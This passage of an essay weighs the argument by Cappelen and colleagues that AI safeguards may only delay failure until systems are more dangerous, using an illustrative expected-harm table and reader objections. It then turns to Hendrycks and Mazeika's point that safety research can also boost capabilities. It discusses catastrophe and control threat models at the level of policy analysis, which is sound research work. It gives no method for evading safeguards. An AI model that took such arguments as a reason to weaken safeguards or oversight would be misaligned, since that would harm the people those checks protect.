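If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. They exempt measures that don't help a technology become more dangerous, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

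Optimists reject the premise that safeguards will certainly fail, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. They add that even if AI helps with safety, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for safeguards to fail. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will always work, but they don't show that failure is certain, which the argument requires.

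A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of harm, and that this harm grows by 20% a year. Suppose also that if no failure has happened yet, the chance of one in a given year is 50% without safeguards and 25% with them. The table gives the expected harm of the first failure if the danger eventually ends, perhaps because researchers solve the problem or governments stop development.

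| Danger ends after | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 10 years | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Never | 1.25 | 2.50 |

If the danger never ends, the safeguards double the expected harm, as the argument implies. If the danger ends after five years, the safeguards reduce the expected harm, because they make it more likely that no failure happens at all. In this example, delay helps only if someone uses the time to end the danger soon enough.

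One objection to the "getting worse" premise is that mitigation can limit the damage even from a powerful system. The reply is that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and equipment, can't undo deaths, and may itself delay failure until systems are more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures might both prevent failures and soften them, like handles on a rock face that a climber can grab as she falls. Such measures could be worth adopting.

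Other critics say that the first failure isn't all that matters. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an objection to the comparison premise, but these critics accept that safeguards make the first failure worse. They deny that a worse first failure means a worse outcome overall. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger but still saves 2,000 lives.

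Cappelen and colleagues accept this objection when the later disasters are certain to happen anyway. They reply that nobody can be sure of that with AI, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and bring a final catastrophe forward. That is possible, but the objection is still strong for ordinary misuse. If failures in the example above could happen every year, instead of ending with the first, halving their annual probability would halve the total expected harm over any period. Most attacks through chatbots can recur in this way, so their argument is weak against a filter that stops poisoners. It is more worrying for a failure from which people could not recover.

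Critics can also argue that a larger first failure might teach people more, or that AI's benefits would outweigh a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that institutions would learn fast enough, and they expect the same problem to arise with the next system. They consider the claim about benefits too speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that if a ban on more powerful AI is humanity's best hope, people should use AI accidents to win support for it. Safeguards that prevented small accidents would remove some of those opportunities. But they also note that a ban would need worldwide agreement, and each country or company has an interest in continuing, so an accident might not lead to one.

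The comparison premise is doubtful for some safety measures. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the paper overlooks a central safety proposal, pausing AI development. A pause doesn't help AI become more powerful, so the argument doesn't count against it. Another reader found the argument troubling but said that people are rushing ahead even without promising ways to control AI. If so, withholding safeguards might do little to slow them. The premise is most plausible when a company would not release or improve its model without the safeguard.

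The common decency premise has exceptions, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would have better results. Cappelen and colleagues call it "a bit desperate" to rely on such exceptions, and it is hard to see what promise would oblige anyone to make a catastrophe worse.

### Effects of safety work on capabilities

Safety research can also make AI more capable directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of training models on human preferences, which can make them better at tasks in general because people prefer smarter models. Similarly, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate. More capable models can avoid some mistakes, but they can also do more damage, so a better safety score doesn't establish that total risk has fallen.

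Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to report how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general abilities, such as recognising images or playing games. Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a higher detection score may only reflect a better model. But some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy, and those are clearer progress in safety.

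Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term risks, or that a well-meaning company must stay ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems don't require advances in capability, that others will make those advances anyway, and that no company can count on keeping a large lead. They also consider the worry that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. In 2022 they replied that many companies still lacked credible safety efforts, though the field should guard against this problem in future. That reply is less reassuring now that a company has launched a model on the basis of its safeguards.

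Reporting a method's effects on both safety and capability would help identify safety methods that mainly make models more capable, but it doesn't determine how much extra capability is acceptable for a given gain in safety. It also misses indirect effects. A biology classifier would pass a test for added capability because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, but it can lead a developer to release a model earlier, as with Fable 5. To count that effect, an evaluator would need to know what Anthropic would have done without the classifier, which can't be learned by testing the model.
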